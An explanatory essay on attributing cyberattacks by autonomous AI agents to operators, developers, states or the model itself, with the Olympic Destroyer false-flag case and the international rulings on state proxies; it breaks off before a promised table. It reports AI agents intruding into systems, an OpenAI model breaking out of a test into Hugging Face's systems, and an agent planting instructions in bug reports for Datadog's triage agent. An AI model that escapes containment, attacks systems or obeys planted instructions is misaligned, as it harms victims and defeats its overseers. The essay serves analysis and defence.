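# Attributing attacks by autonomous AI agents to operators, developers and the model itself

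## What attribution means and who the candidates are

In computer security, attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. For most of the field's history, investigators looked for the person who typed the commands and for whoever that person worked for. AI agents complicate this search. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, choosing and taking actions to complete a task. By 2026, agents were breaking into computer systems with little human direction. Responsibility for such a break-in may fall on the person who started the agent, the company that trained the model, a state behind either of them or, some argue, the model itself.

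On 27 February 2026 an account named hackerbot-claw submitted an attack disguised as a proposed change to a project that the software company Datadog keeps on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An alarm went off within a minute, but eighteen minutes later a second attempt ran the attacker's code inside Datadog's automated build system, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*. Datadog's safeguards kept the intruder away from anything valuable. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, quoted the account's profile at the time, which read "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and included a request for donations in cryptocurrency.

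Claude Opus 4.5 is a model from Anthropic, but anyone can type that line into a profile, so it does not establish who was responsible. Hamsen and colleagues do not name an operator, the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its task. The account has since disappeared from GitHub.

### Kinds of attribution

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution means finding which machines, people or organisation carried out an attack, using evidence such as its origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a government's decision to name publicly who it holds responsible. This statement often rests on intelligence and cannot by itself justify countermeasures under international law. Legal attribution is the rule by which an act counts in law as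 the act of a state.

That last term applies only to states. When a domestic court orders a person or company to pay for or repair a harm, or punishes them for it, the term is liability.

An example adapted from Chen and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. An officer in a military cyber unit disables another country's power grid, and investigators trace the act to that officer beyond doubt. The act is legally attributable to the state if the officer used official infrastructure and acted in an official capacity, even if nobody authorised it, but not if the officer used the same access purely for private gain. The technical finding is the same in both cases, and the injured government might accuse the officer's state in both, or in neither for diplomatic reasons. In the private case, a criminal court could still convict the officer even though no state is responsible for the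 act.

Technical attribution can also be wrong. Sharma blamed hackerbot-claw for the worst incident of that week, the takeover of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* quotes a Trivy maintainer who thought that a second account involved was "likely the same attacker". The researcher Rami McCarthy (ramimac, 2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, lists the claim against hackerbot-claw as false because the second account belonged to somebody else, who stole the credential. McCarthy cites a review by Aqua, the company behind Trivy, which found that the bot's behaviour differed from the other events. Two intruders had used the same weakness within hours of each other, and hackerbot-claw, which had advertised itself, was blamed for both intrusions.

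Moral blame is also a separate matter, and people do not assign it as a court would. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. Participants also judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored its evaluation results for profit or had never run the evaluations. A court that had to decide what the developer knew would be unlikely to treat those two cases alike.

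### The chain of parties

A break-in by an AI agent could be attributed to up to seven candidates. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. Somebody else may have modified it, for instance by training it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A third party may have built the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The operator starts the agent. A host supplies the computing power, and a state may be backing the operator. The last candidate is the model itself.

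Builders of harnesses are easy to overlook, partly because many mean no harm. BoostSecurity reported that hackerbot-claw ran on OpenClaw, an existing agent program. The company ThreatBook published CyberStrikeAI as a tool for testing defences, and attackers used it to automate attacks. ThreatBook then withdrew it, as The Hacker News reported in *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Independent copies remain available, so the company cannot stop others from using the tool.

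The number of agents in an attack is a poor guide to the number of people behind it. Acronis's *BOSSAI* describes one operator who ran twelve agents against organisations in eleven countries. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026.

Csernatoni and Pawlak also describe a case that includes most links in the chain. APT28, a Russian state-backed hacking group, attacked Ukrainian targets with a tool that queried an openly published model through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models. An investigator who stopped at the host would have traced the attack to the United States. Even when an operation originates from government infrastructure, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, treats that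 origin as "usually insufficient evidence" against the state, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes. The same paper describes a framework that separates the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. A finding on one does not entail a finding on another.

One party can fill several roles, and several parties can be candidates for the same one. When an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI was both developer and operator. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the user whose request triggered the act or the organisation that deployed it. That question nearly arose at Datadog. A few hours after its first attack, hackerbot-claw filed two bug reports containing instructions for the Datadog AI agent that sorts incoming reports.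 The agent refused. Had it complied, Datadog's agent would have done the damage, on Datadog's account, at a stranger's request.

### How an agent works, and where its traces stay

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. The harness turns that text into action. It sends the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a plan and a request to use one of the tools, for example to run a command. The harness runs the command and returns the result. The model assesses the result and picks the next step. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that agents can chain together dozens of actions in this way without human input. Every round requires a call to the model, so whoever runs the model can keep a record of the attack as it unfolds.

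Who that is depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can log use and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run and alter the model on their own machines. The two categories overlap, because companies also sell access to open-weight models on their servers.

| | Hosted by its developer | Open weights, served by another company | Open weights, run by the operator |
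|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Developer | Serving company | Operator alone |
| Account data | Developer | Serving company | None for the model |
| Power to cut access | Developer | Serving company, over its own customers | Nobody, unless the operator rents the machines |
| Power to alter the model | Developer | Anyone who downloads it | Operator |

Self-hosting therefore matters more than open weights for tracing an attack. The tracing method in *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) covers open models that a provider serves, but not models that operators run themselves. Defenders also use self-hosted models for privacy. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had analysed its intruder's commands with an open-weight model on its own infrastructure, so that none of the data left the company.

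A government can also order a company to restrict access to a model it hosts. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. No comparable order could recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Chocron and colleagues describe how, even with a hosted model, no single party sees the whole attack. The victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but not the model calls. The provider sees the calls and the account that paid for them, but not what the agent did in the outside world, and it cannot quickly find one session among a great many. The operator controls the tools, the instructions and the machine that runs the harness. Matching the victim's records with the provider's identifies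 an account, but investigators must still connect that account to a person.

Writers disagree about how much of this is new. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect agents to make attribution harder, because thousands of them can act for one person without any outward sign of it and because machines can generate false signals. Chocron and colleagues argue that agents "are not inherently more anonymous than humans", since they use the same networks and accounts and leave much the same data behind. They think existing methods work for a single incident but not for a large number, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. The Trivy confusion fits either account. It involved a supposed agent, but investigators made the familiar mistake of treating two intruders who had got in the same way as one.

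### How much the human decides

Agent attacks fall roughly into three levels of autonomy, depending on how much a human decides. At the lowest level, a human approves each action, so the operator controls the attack as fully as with any other hacking tool. But techniques are weaker evidence of who carried out the attack, because investigators have long recognised attackers partly by their habits, and some of those habits now come from the model.

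In intermediate cases, a human chooses the targets and the agent works out the rest. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached fourteen companies this way. This weakens the link between the operator and each act. The novice plainly meant to break in, but may not have known what the agents did once inside. The evidence against an operator can still be strong. The novice left "gaping holes" in the work, and in another AI-assisted operation, described in *bissa scanner exposed ai assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (The DFIR Report, 2026), alert settings written into the harness led to a single Telegram user.

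At the top, no human chooses the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance put the July intrusion at this level in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), writing that "No human directed the attack." This weakens the link between the operator and the attack as a whole. The operator is still connected to it by the decision to run the agent with certain powers and restraints, but that decision may have been innocent. Chocron and colleagues count such cases as unintentional harm, and add that the label does not settle whether the operator bears responsibility. A state's link to the attack weakens as well, because the tests of international law depend on whether the state directed or controlled the conduct.

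An agent can carry out every step of an attack that a human ordered, so the agent's share of the work doesn't determine where an attack belongs on this scale. Axios, in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), contrasted earlier attacks, in which AI handled single tasks, with the Hugging Face breach, which an agent system executed from start to finish. The middle and top of the scale may look identical to the victim. The operator has the instructions that would distinguish them, and so does the provider if the model is hosted.

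An operator who gives an agent more autonomy can still be responsible for what it does. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that responds to criticism by publishing a personal attack on the critic. In that case, the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may even bear the main liability if the system let the agent publish such attacks without meaningful review. The argument concerns harm to reputations, and a court might not apply it to break-ins, but it implies that a person can be held responsible for granting an agent autonomy.

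### Three questions for every case

Autonomy mostly weakens control, and self-hosting mostly removes evidence. An attack can involve either one without the other, so it helps to ask in every case who could see the evidence, who controlled the act, and what rule applies.

For hackerbot-claw, Datadog could see the proposed changes and its own system's logs, and GitHub could see the account's activity. If the profile was accurate and the model was hosted, the model's provider had the prompts. Control is harder to judge. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, warned software maintainers of an "autonomous attack campaign", and according to its published description of its method, the bot scanned for weak projects by itself, which would put it between the middle and the top of the scale. But a person who picked the targets and had an agent carry out the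 attacks could have left much the same traces. Nothing in Datadog's account points to a state, so the obvious rule to apply is ordinary computer-crime law, though someone would first have to find the operator.

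## Olympic Destroyer, 2018: how investigators trace an attack

Nobody could check the identity displayed on the hackerbot-claw profile. Investigators faced a more elaborate version of this problem in February 2018, when malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The attackers had built another hacking group's fingerprint into the malware. Humans planned and ran the operation without AI agents, so it shows how attribution worked before agents existed and which of its methods relied on the attackers being human.

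### The attack and the first suspects

Around the time of the opening ceremony on 9 February, display screens and Wi-Fi failed and the Games' website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets. At a company that supplied IT to the Games, laptops restarted by themselves and displayed a prompt for a recovery key. The attack hit thousands of computers, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020). The attackers had been inside the supplier's network since December, and in January they collected passwords from more than 16,000 of its machines.

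Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. Its main part was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. On each machine it gathered stored passwords, added them to its code and used them to log in elsewhere. A second part, the wiper, overwrote files in shared network folders for an hour, then deleted backups and left the computer unable to restart. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that the attack disabled the lifts and gates at one ski resort.

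Within a week, security companies had found links to groups in several countries. Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, saw similarities to NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread from Ukraine in 2017. Intezer Labs, an Israeli company, reported a connection to Chinese groups. Recorded Future noticed a resemblance to the malware of Lazarus, a North Korean group, but its *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) declined to name anyone and warned that such a mixture of clues might itself be a false flag, evidence that an attacker plants to make an attack look like someone else's work. About two weeks later, The Washington Post blamed Russian military spies, citing two anonymous US officials.

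### What investigators look for

Most investigations begin with indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of a break-in. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes three kinds. An atomic indicator is a single item, such as an internet address. A computed indicator is a value calculated from data, such as a hash that identifies a file. A behavioural indicator is a combination of actions that may match a known attacker's earlier operations. In Pyeongchang, a hotel gave Kaspersky access to an infected server and its network logs, which recorded repeated connections to an address in Argentina.

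That address led investigators to the attackers' infrastructure, meaning the servers, domains and accounts they worked from. A Bulgarian reseller told Kaspersky that it had sold the Argentine server in October 2017 to a customer called Simon, who used an encrypted email service and connected from an address in Norway. The Norwegian address belonged to NordVPN, a commercial service that hides its users' locations and accepts bitcoin. Kaspersky also linked the server to a domain with a Microsoft-like name and Swedish contact details. The email address behind that domain was also the contact for a small network in Kazakhstan. The trail stopped there, before investigators had found a real name.

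A trail like this is still useful because attackers reuse infrastructure to save money and effort, so the same server in two attacks suggests a connection between them. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) turned this kind of search into a method. It describes each step of an intrusion as an event in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Analysts draw these four features as the corners of a diamond and "pivot" from a known corner to an unknown one. Kaspersky went from the victim's logs to the infrastructure, and from there to the persona who had paid for it. A second search started from a capability, a hidden access program on the hotel's network. Its code closely resembled scripts in malicious emails about the Olympics, and those emails revealed many more targets.

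Each feature in the model has its own confidence value, so an analyst can be certain about a server without being certain who owns it. Cisco Talos has since warned that pivoting can mislead when one group breaks in and another takes over, because a clue from one stage may lead analysts to the wrong group for the next.

Investigators can also compare an attack's code with earlier malware, and a match is stronger evidence when fewer people could have obtained the code. Rid and Buchanan cite Duqu, a spying program that shared key parts with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Because that code was not widely available, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both programs. The Chinese link to Olympic Destroyer was weaker. Intezer found that the malware shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password stealer used by a Chinese group, APT3, but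 that tool derived from Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Olympic Destroyer also contained a function for generating encryption keys that Intezer had seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. Talos found a wiping routine and a file name that resembled those of Lazarus, but a published report had already described both, so anyone could have copied them.

Investigators also compare attackers' habits. Lazarus had protected its malware with passwords of more than thirty characters and kept them out of the code. Olympic Destroyer used the password "123" and stored it in the code, which made the protection almost pointless. The attackers' use of NordVPN and a hosting company that accepts bitcoin reminded Kaspersky of Sofacy, a Russian-language group, though both services were open to any customer.

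Language and working hours are easier to fake, as Rid and Buchanan point out, yet investigators often use them. In 2014 US prosecutors noted that a group of Chinese officers had set their control servers to pause at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The Pyeongchang attackers worked mostly outside Korean office hours, which could mean either that they lived in a distant time zone or that they wanted to avoid notice. One of their emails asked athletes to "pay attention to the changed living conditions in the hotel complex". The awkward English suggests a foreign writer, but it doesn't show which country the writer came from.

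North Korea had little apparent motive, since its leader's sister attended the ceremony. Russia had a grievance because, on 5 December 2017, the International Olympic Committee had barred its athletes from competing under the Russian flag over state-sponsored doping. The indictment describes the attack as a response to this decision, but it also dates the first preparations to early November, and Simon had bought the Argentine server a month before that. The attackers may have expected the ban, but anyone who wanted to frame Russia could have expected it too.

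Victims and security companies rarely get further than this. Intelligence agencies can, because they have a broader range of sources, which Rid and Buchanan call a wider "aperture". After intruders broke into US military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human informants and overhead images. They compared images taken over time to see whether suspected buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

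### The forged header

On 13 February Kaspersky found what looked like decisive evidence against Lazarus. Microsoft's development tools write a block of data called the Rich header into most Windows programs. It lists the tools that built the program and how many components each contributed. Microsoft has never documented it, and few programmers have reason to think about it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file known to Kaspersky.

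Securelist later wrote that the match "seemed too good to be true", and the company did not name Lazarus while its analysts compared the header with the program itself. The header indicated that the wiper was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The analysts then built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version and got a completely different header, because somebody had copied the wiper's header from a Lazarus file.

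A second version of the wiper supported this conclusion. Its header was genuine, and its makers had removed the one-hour delay before shutdown, apparently because they were in a hurry. According to the file's timestamp, they built it at 10:42 GMT on 9 February (7:42 p.m. in Korea). The indictment gives the same time for the wiper's launch in the IT supplier's network. Timestamps are easy to alter, but this match suggests that the attackers did not alter this one, unless prosecutors took the launch time from the file itself.

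Discovering that the fingerprint was forged did not show who had forged it. Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, told reporters he was certain the attackers had planted it but did not know who they were, SBS reported.

### Weighing the suspects

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Investigators study how the attack worked at the tactical level, its overall design and the attacker's profile at the operational level, and who was responsible and why at the strategic level. Certainty tends to fall from one level to the next, because each requires investigators to add more judgement to the evidence. By March 2018 Kaspersky could explain the wiper in great detail but could not name its makers.

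Analysts often identify an attacker using the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* summarises it as listing every plausible suspect, then asking which clues fit each one and which contradict it. Qintel's *From Chatter to Chain of Custody* advises analysts to include a false flag among the hypotheses and to score only the contradictions. This protects against planted evidence, since a forger chooses clues that fit the innocent party.

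The table below applies the method to five clues. The scores are illustrative and do not come from any investigator. They range from 0, for a clue that is easy to explain if the suspect carried out the attack, to 3, for one that is very hard to explain. Each cell shows the score before the forgery was discovered, followed by the score after.

| Clue | Lazarus (North Korea) | APT3 or APT10 (China) | Russian military intelligence |
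|---|---|---|---|
| Rich header known only from Lazarus files | 0 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Wiping code and file name like those of Lazarus | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Key function known only from APT10 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Password "123" stored in the code | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Apparent motive | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Total | 4 → 4 | 5 → 1 | 5 → 0 |

At first Lazarus has the lowest total, because the header outweighs the doubts about motive and method. Once the header proves false, it counts slightly against Lazarus, which would have had to frame itself. The other code similarities also lose their value as evidence, since the attacker was evidently willing to copy code to mislead. The scores now make Lazarus an unlikely suspect, but they are a poor basis for accusing Russia. Russia leads China by only one point, for motive, and a group that wanted to frame Russia would score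 about as well. Securelist also raised the possibility that somebody was trying to frame Sofacy.

An honest report has to convey such doubts. Rid and Buchanan recommend language that expresses probability, and US intelligence agencies have a directive on the subject. Analysts commonly label a conclusion as high, moderate or low confidence and, as Zeltser advises, state what would change their minds. Talos was only moderately confident that Olympic Destroyer was the malware used in the attack, let alone about who had written it. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that the governments it studied gave levels of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

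### What the indictment added

On 15 October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, the Russian military intelligence agency. Security researchers call the unit Sandworm. Four days later Britain publicly blamed Russia, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* lists. Kaspersky's comparison with Sofacy had pointed to the country that the US accused, but to a different group.

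According to the indictment, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer, and Anatoliy Kovalev wrote deceptive emails. In the months before the attack, the officers allegedly studied Lazarus malware to imitate it. Another officer allegedly created email accounts using infrastructure also used in the attack. Shortly after the wiper ran, according to the indictment, members of the group logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the damage.

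The indictment does not explain how prosecutors learned that the officers had studied Lazarus files and read the news in Moscow, which none of the victims could have seen. Some of the evidence probably came from companies, since the attackers had sent emails from Gmail accounts and the US Department of Justice's press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), thanks Google for its help. The press release also thanks Britain's intelligence services, and it states that the charges are only accusations and that the defendants are presumed innocent. Rid and Buchanan had noticed a similar pattern in the 2014 indictment of Chinese officers, which described the intrusions in detail but revealed little of the evidence for who was behind them.

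The group's later targets strengthen the case. Kaspersky's *Olympic Destroyer is back, targeting chemical, biological and nuclear threat protection entities* reports that the group was active again. The indictment accuses Unit 74455 of attacking the international chemical weapons watchdog and a British defence laboratory in April 2018, while both were examining the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer. Few governments other than Russia's had an obvious interest in both that investigation and the Olympics.

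### Which clues survive an agent

Many of these clues exist because human attackers reuse code to save time and work when they are awake. An AI model can write new code for each victim, which leaves investigators less to compare, and two strangers who use the same model may produce similar programs. An agent can also work around the clock, and it would probably have written the message to the athletes in fluent English.

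The skill an attack requires also becomes a poorer guide to who is behind it. Rid and Buchanan reasoned that few governments could have built and tested Stuxnet, which shortened the list of suspects. But the novice who breached fourteen companies with vague prompts shows that, for less demanding attacks, operators may no longer need that skill themselves. Identifying the model from its traces may help, though a popular model has many users.

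Other clues, which depend on what an attacker needs and wants, should stay useful longer. Somebody has to pay for servers and, with a hosted model, for the model's use. Zeltser notes that prosecutors in the case of the emails stolen from the US Democratic National Committee found that one pool of cryptocurrency had paid for both servers and domains. An agent still needs infrastructure, although it could replace servers more often than a person would. Investigators can infer a human's interests from the targets only if a human chose them, so they learn much less about an operator whose agent looks for any weak system, as hackerbot-claw apparently did.

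When stolen data is used, investigators again have a person to look for, because somebody must sell it, publish it or act on it. In *US v Morenets* (2018), prosecutors described how Russian officers had published stolen information under the name of an invented activist group, through accounts that Unit 74455 maintained. This kind of clue helps less with sabotage. In the Olympic case, the nearest equivalent was the attackers' visit to the Moscow server to see what they had achieved.

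Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that machines can generate false signals. This is the most serious recent argument that agents will make attacks harder to attribute, and Olympic Destroyer shows why. By the US account, the officers spent months preparing their imitation of Lazarus. They still copied a header that contradicted the rest of the program, and somebody forgot to include it in a later version. An agent could plausibly study the same samples in hours, build the wiper with the old tools so that the header was consistent, and disguise every copy, in which case Kaspersky would have found nothing wrong when it made its comparison.

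Chocron and colleagues give the best reply, which is that agents use the same networks and accounts as people. This holds even if nobody detects the forgery, because a perfect Lazarus header would not have erased the Bulgarian reseller's records or the login in Moscow. The software that runs agents can also leave revealing files behind. Chocron and colleagues' argument is stronger than Csernatoni and Pawlak's when investigators can obtain account and payment records, but weaker when they have only the malware, a kind of evidence that Talos already distrusted in 2018.

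Obtaining those records takes time and cooperation. The indictment came thirty-two months after the opening ceremony. The Justice Department thanked four technology companies and authorities in five countries for their help with the Olympic attack and the others covered by the indictment.

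## Nicaragua, Tadić and Bosnia: when a state answers for a group it supports

According to the US, serving officers of Russian military intelligence built and launched Olympic Destroyer. If that is right, the attack was legally an act of Russia, because an intelligence agency is part of the state. It is harder to decide whether a state is responsible for a proxy, which is a person or group that acts for the state without being part of it. An example is a criminal gang that takes money and malware from a government and attacks that government's enemies. International courts ruled on when a state is responsible for such groups in cases about rebels and militias, and lawyers now apply those rulings to hackers.

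### The Articles on State Responsibility

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted the basic rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Chen and colleagues report that international courts treat its articles on attribution as customary law, although the text is not a treaty. Customary law binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. A state generally does not answer for what private people do. The articles define the exceptions and what counts as the state's own conduct.

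Article 4 covers a state's organs, from ministries and armies down to the most junior official acting in an official capacity. Article 5 adds outside bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket. Chen and colleagues' example from cyberspace is a private security firm that a government contracts to defend national networks.

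Under Article 7, the state answers for these organs and bodies even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the classic case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their status and the means it gave them.

Under Article 8, the conduct of a private person or group counts as the state's if they acted on its instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough. Instructions can be a single order or request. Direction suggests a continuing relationship in which the state takes the lead. Chen and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a long-term project, as a possible example if anyone proves who was behind it. Most of the debate has been about control.

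Finally, under Article 11, a state can take on somebody else's conduct after the event if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 at first acted as private individuals. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities endorsed it, which made the occupation an act of Iran. Approval alone is not enough, so a president who merely applauds a hacking group has not adopted its attacks.

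### Nicaragua v. United States, 1986

From 1981 the United States financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. They grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states. The court found that the US had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra group, the FDN. American advisers had also worked closely with the rebels on some operations and given them intelligence about government troops. Nicaragua argued that the contras were an American mercenary army, and that their killings, kidnappings and torture of civilians were therefore American acts.

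The court had an easier decision to make about a separate group of attackers, Latin American operatives employed by the CIA. They blew up an oil pipeline in 1983 and laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports in early 1984. The court attributed these attacks to the United States because it paid, instructed and supervised the operatives. The CIA had tried to hide its role. According to Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, the agency told the FDN to claim some of the attacks, and President Reagan said on television that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines. These simple false flags made no difference to legal attribution once the court had established who gave the orders.

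For the contras themselves, the International Court of Justice asked whether they depended on the United States so completely that the law should treat them as one of its organs. The court found too little evidence of this. The contras had kept fighting after Congress stopped military aid in October 1984. Their dependence on the US in earlier years gave it the potential to control them, but Nicaragua had not shown how far the US used that potential.

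For the individual abuses, the court held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in financing, training and supplying the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough to make the US responsible. The contras could have committed the abuses without US control, so Nicaragua would have had to prove that the US had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

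The United States still lost much of the case, because a state answers for its own conduct. Arming and training the contras was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua, and the CIA had given the FDN a manual that advised "neutralizing" judges and officials. The ruling separates responsibility for helping a group from responsibility for what the group then does. This protects a state from answering for crimes it did not choose, but it also lets a government that wants such crimes avoid responsibility for them by being careful not to order them.

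### Tadić, 1999

Thirteen years later, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) rejected the effective control test as a rule for every case. They were trying an individual, Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians in the Prijedor region of Bosnia. After Serb forces took over the area in 1992, they held non-Serb civilians in several prison facilities, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*.

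Some of the charges were for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, a category of crime that applies only in an international conflict. The fighting looked like a civil war between Bosnians, but it would count as international if the Bosnian Serb army was acting for the neighbouring Yugoslav state, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The trial judges applied the effective control test and acquitted Tadić on those charges, and the prosecution appealed.

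The first of the appeal judges' two reasons for a different test was the purpose of the rules, which is to stop states from escaping responsibility by having private people do their work. They saw no reason to set the same high threshold for every kind of proxy. When a state hires one person to blow up a power station, a victim must show that the state gave specific instructions for the attack or publicly approved it afterwards. The same applies to a loose crowd. But an organised group has commanders and rules that its members normally obey, so a state that controls the group as a whole does not need to order each act.

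The judges called this overall control. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the state must support the group, for instance with money, training or equipment, and help to organise or plan its activities. A state that does both is responsible even for acts it forbade. The judges compared this with a state's responsibility for its own soldiers. In the 1920s Mexico argued that it was not responsible for soldiers who had been ordered to protect a group of Americans from a mob and instead joined in killing them. A claims commission disagreed. It reasoned that soldiers who loot or kill are nearly always disobeying a superior, so if Mexico's argument were accepted, states would be responsible for almost no such acts.

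Their second, weaker reason was that earlier tribunals had already used a looser test for armed groups. In one of the precedents, Iranian revolutionary guards forced Americans from their home in February 1979 and held them in a hotel. The tribunal held Iran responsible, but the guards were doing the work of a police force that had lost control of the country. Article 9 of the 2001 Articles covers that situation separately, and it does not depend on the state controlling the group. In another precedent, the killer belonged to an irregular auxiliary of the Mexican army, which made him close to an ordinary soldier.

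The appeal judges found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. This made the conflict international, and the judges convicted Tadić of grave breaches.

### The Bosnian genocide judgment, 2007

The International Court of Justice answered in a case about the same army. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. Bosnia's claim against Serbia and Montenegro was the first by one country against another for breaches of the Genocide Convention (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). Montenegro became independent before the judgment, which left Serbia as the only defendant.

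The court first considered complete dependence and clarified what Nicaragua had left vague. A group with no official status can still count as a state organ under Article 4 if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. Chen and colleagues describe this as having no operational autonomy. The threshold is very high because the state then answers for everything the group does in that role, including acts against orders, and nobody has to examine each operation. Belgrade had supplied the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers, but the army did not meet the threshold because the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy and kept some real independence.

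Bosnia then had to satisfy Article 8. The court kept the effective control test and found no proof that Belgrade had ordered, directed or controlled the massacre. On the evidence, the army's own staff had decided to kill the men of Srebrenica.

Bosnia had relied on Tadić, but the court declined to follow it for two main reasons. First, the Yugoslav tribunal was trying an individual and did not need to rule on state responsibility. The court said overall control might be a good test of whether a conflict is international, but state responsibility could have a different test. Second, the court objected that overall control stretches the link between a state and the act "almost to breaking point", when a state should answer only for its own conduct.

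The tribunal had already replied to the first point. In its view, both questions are about whether private people were acting as part of the state, so the answer cannot depend on which court is asking. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it does not address the second objection, which is about how much risk a state should bear when it backs a group it cannot fully command. People who care most about deterring states from using proxies will tend to prefer Tadić.

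The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. *Bosnian genocide case* summarises his view as being that overall control is the better test when the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes. He also objected to how the court handled evidence. Serbia had produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the court did not insist on full copies. Al-Khasawneh argued that it should either have demanded them or been readier to draw inferences against Serbia. Victims rarely hold the documents that would prove control, so a strict test is even harder to meet when the court is also strict about evidence.

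The International Court of Justice still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Genocide Convention contains a separate duty to prevent genocide. Serbia did nothing to stop the killing, even though it had great influence over the Bosnian Serb army and should have known of the danger.

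### Supplying malware

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies these rules to cyber operations with few changes. Its Rule 15 covers state organs and bodies with governmental authority, and Rule 17 covers hackers and other private actors. Most courts and scholars still accept the effective control test. Chen and colleagues cite the published positions of the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland as support for using it in cyber operations.

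On this view, giving a group malware is like giving the contras rifles, because the group can decide whether to use it, against whom and when. Chen and colleagues add that a state does not control hackers merely by funding, sheltering, encouraging or tolerating them. They contrast this with an example from the manual, in which a state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a product that other countries use. The state supervises the work and makes sure the product reaches its targets. It shapes the operation from beginning to end and could stop it at any point.

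Suppose an organised criminal group attacks a foreign hospital with malware that a state gave it. Whether the attack is attributed to the state depends on what else the state did, as the table shows.

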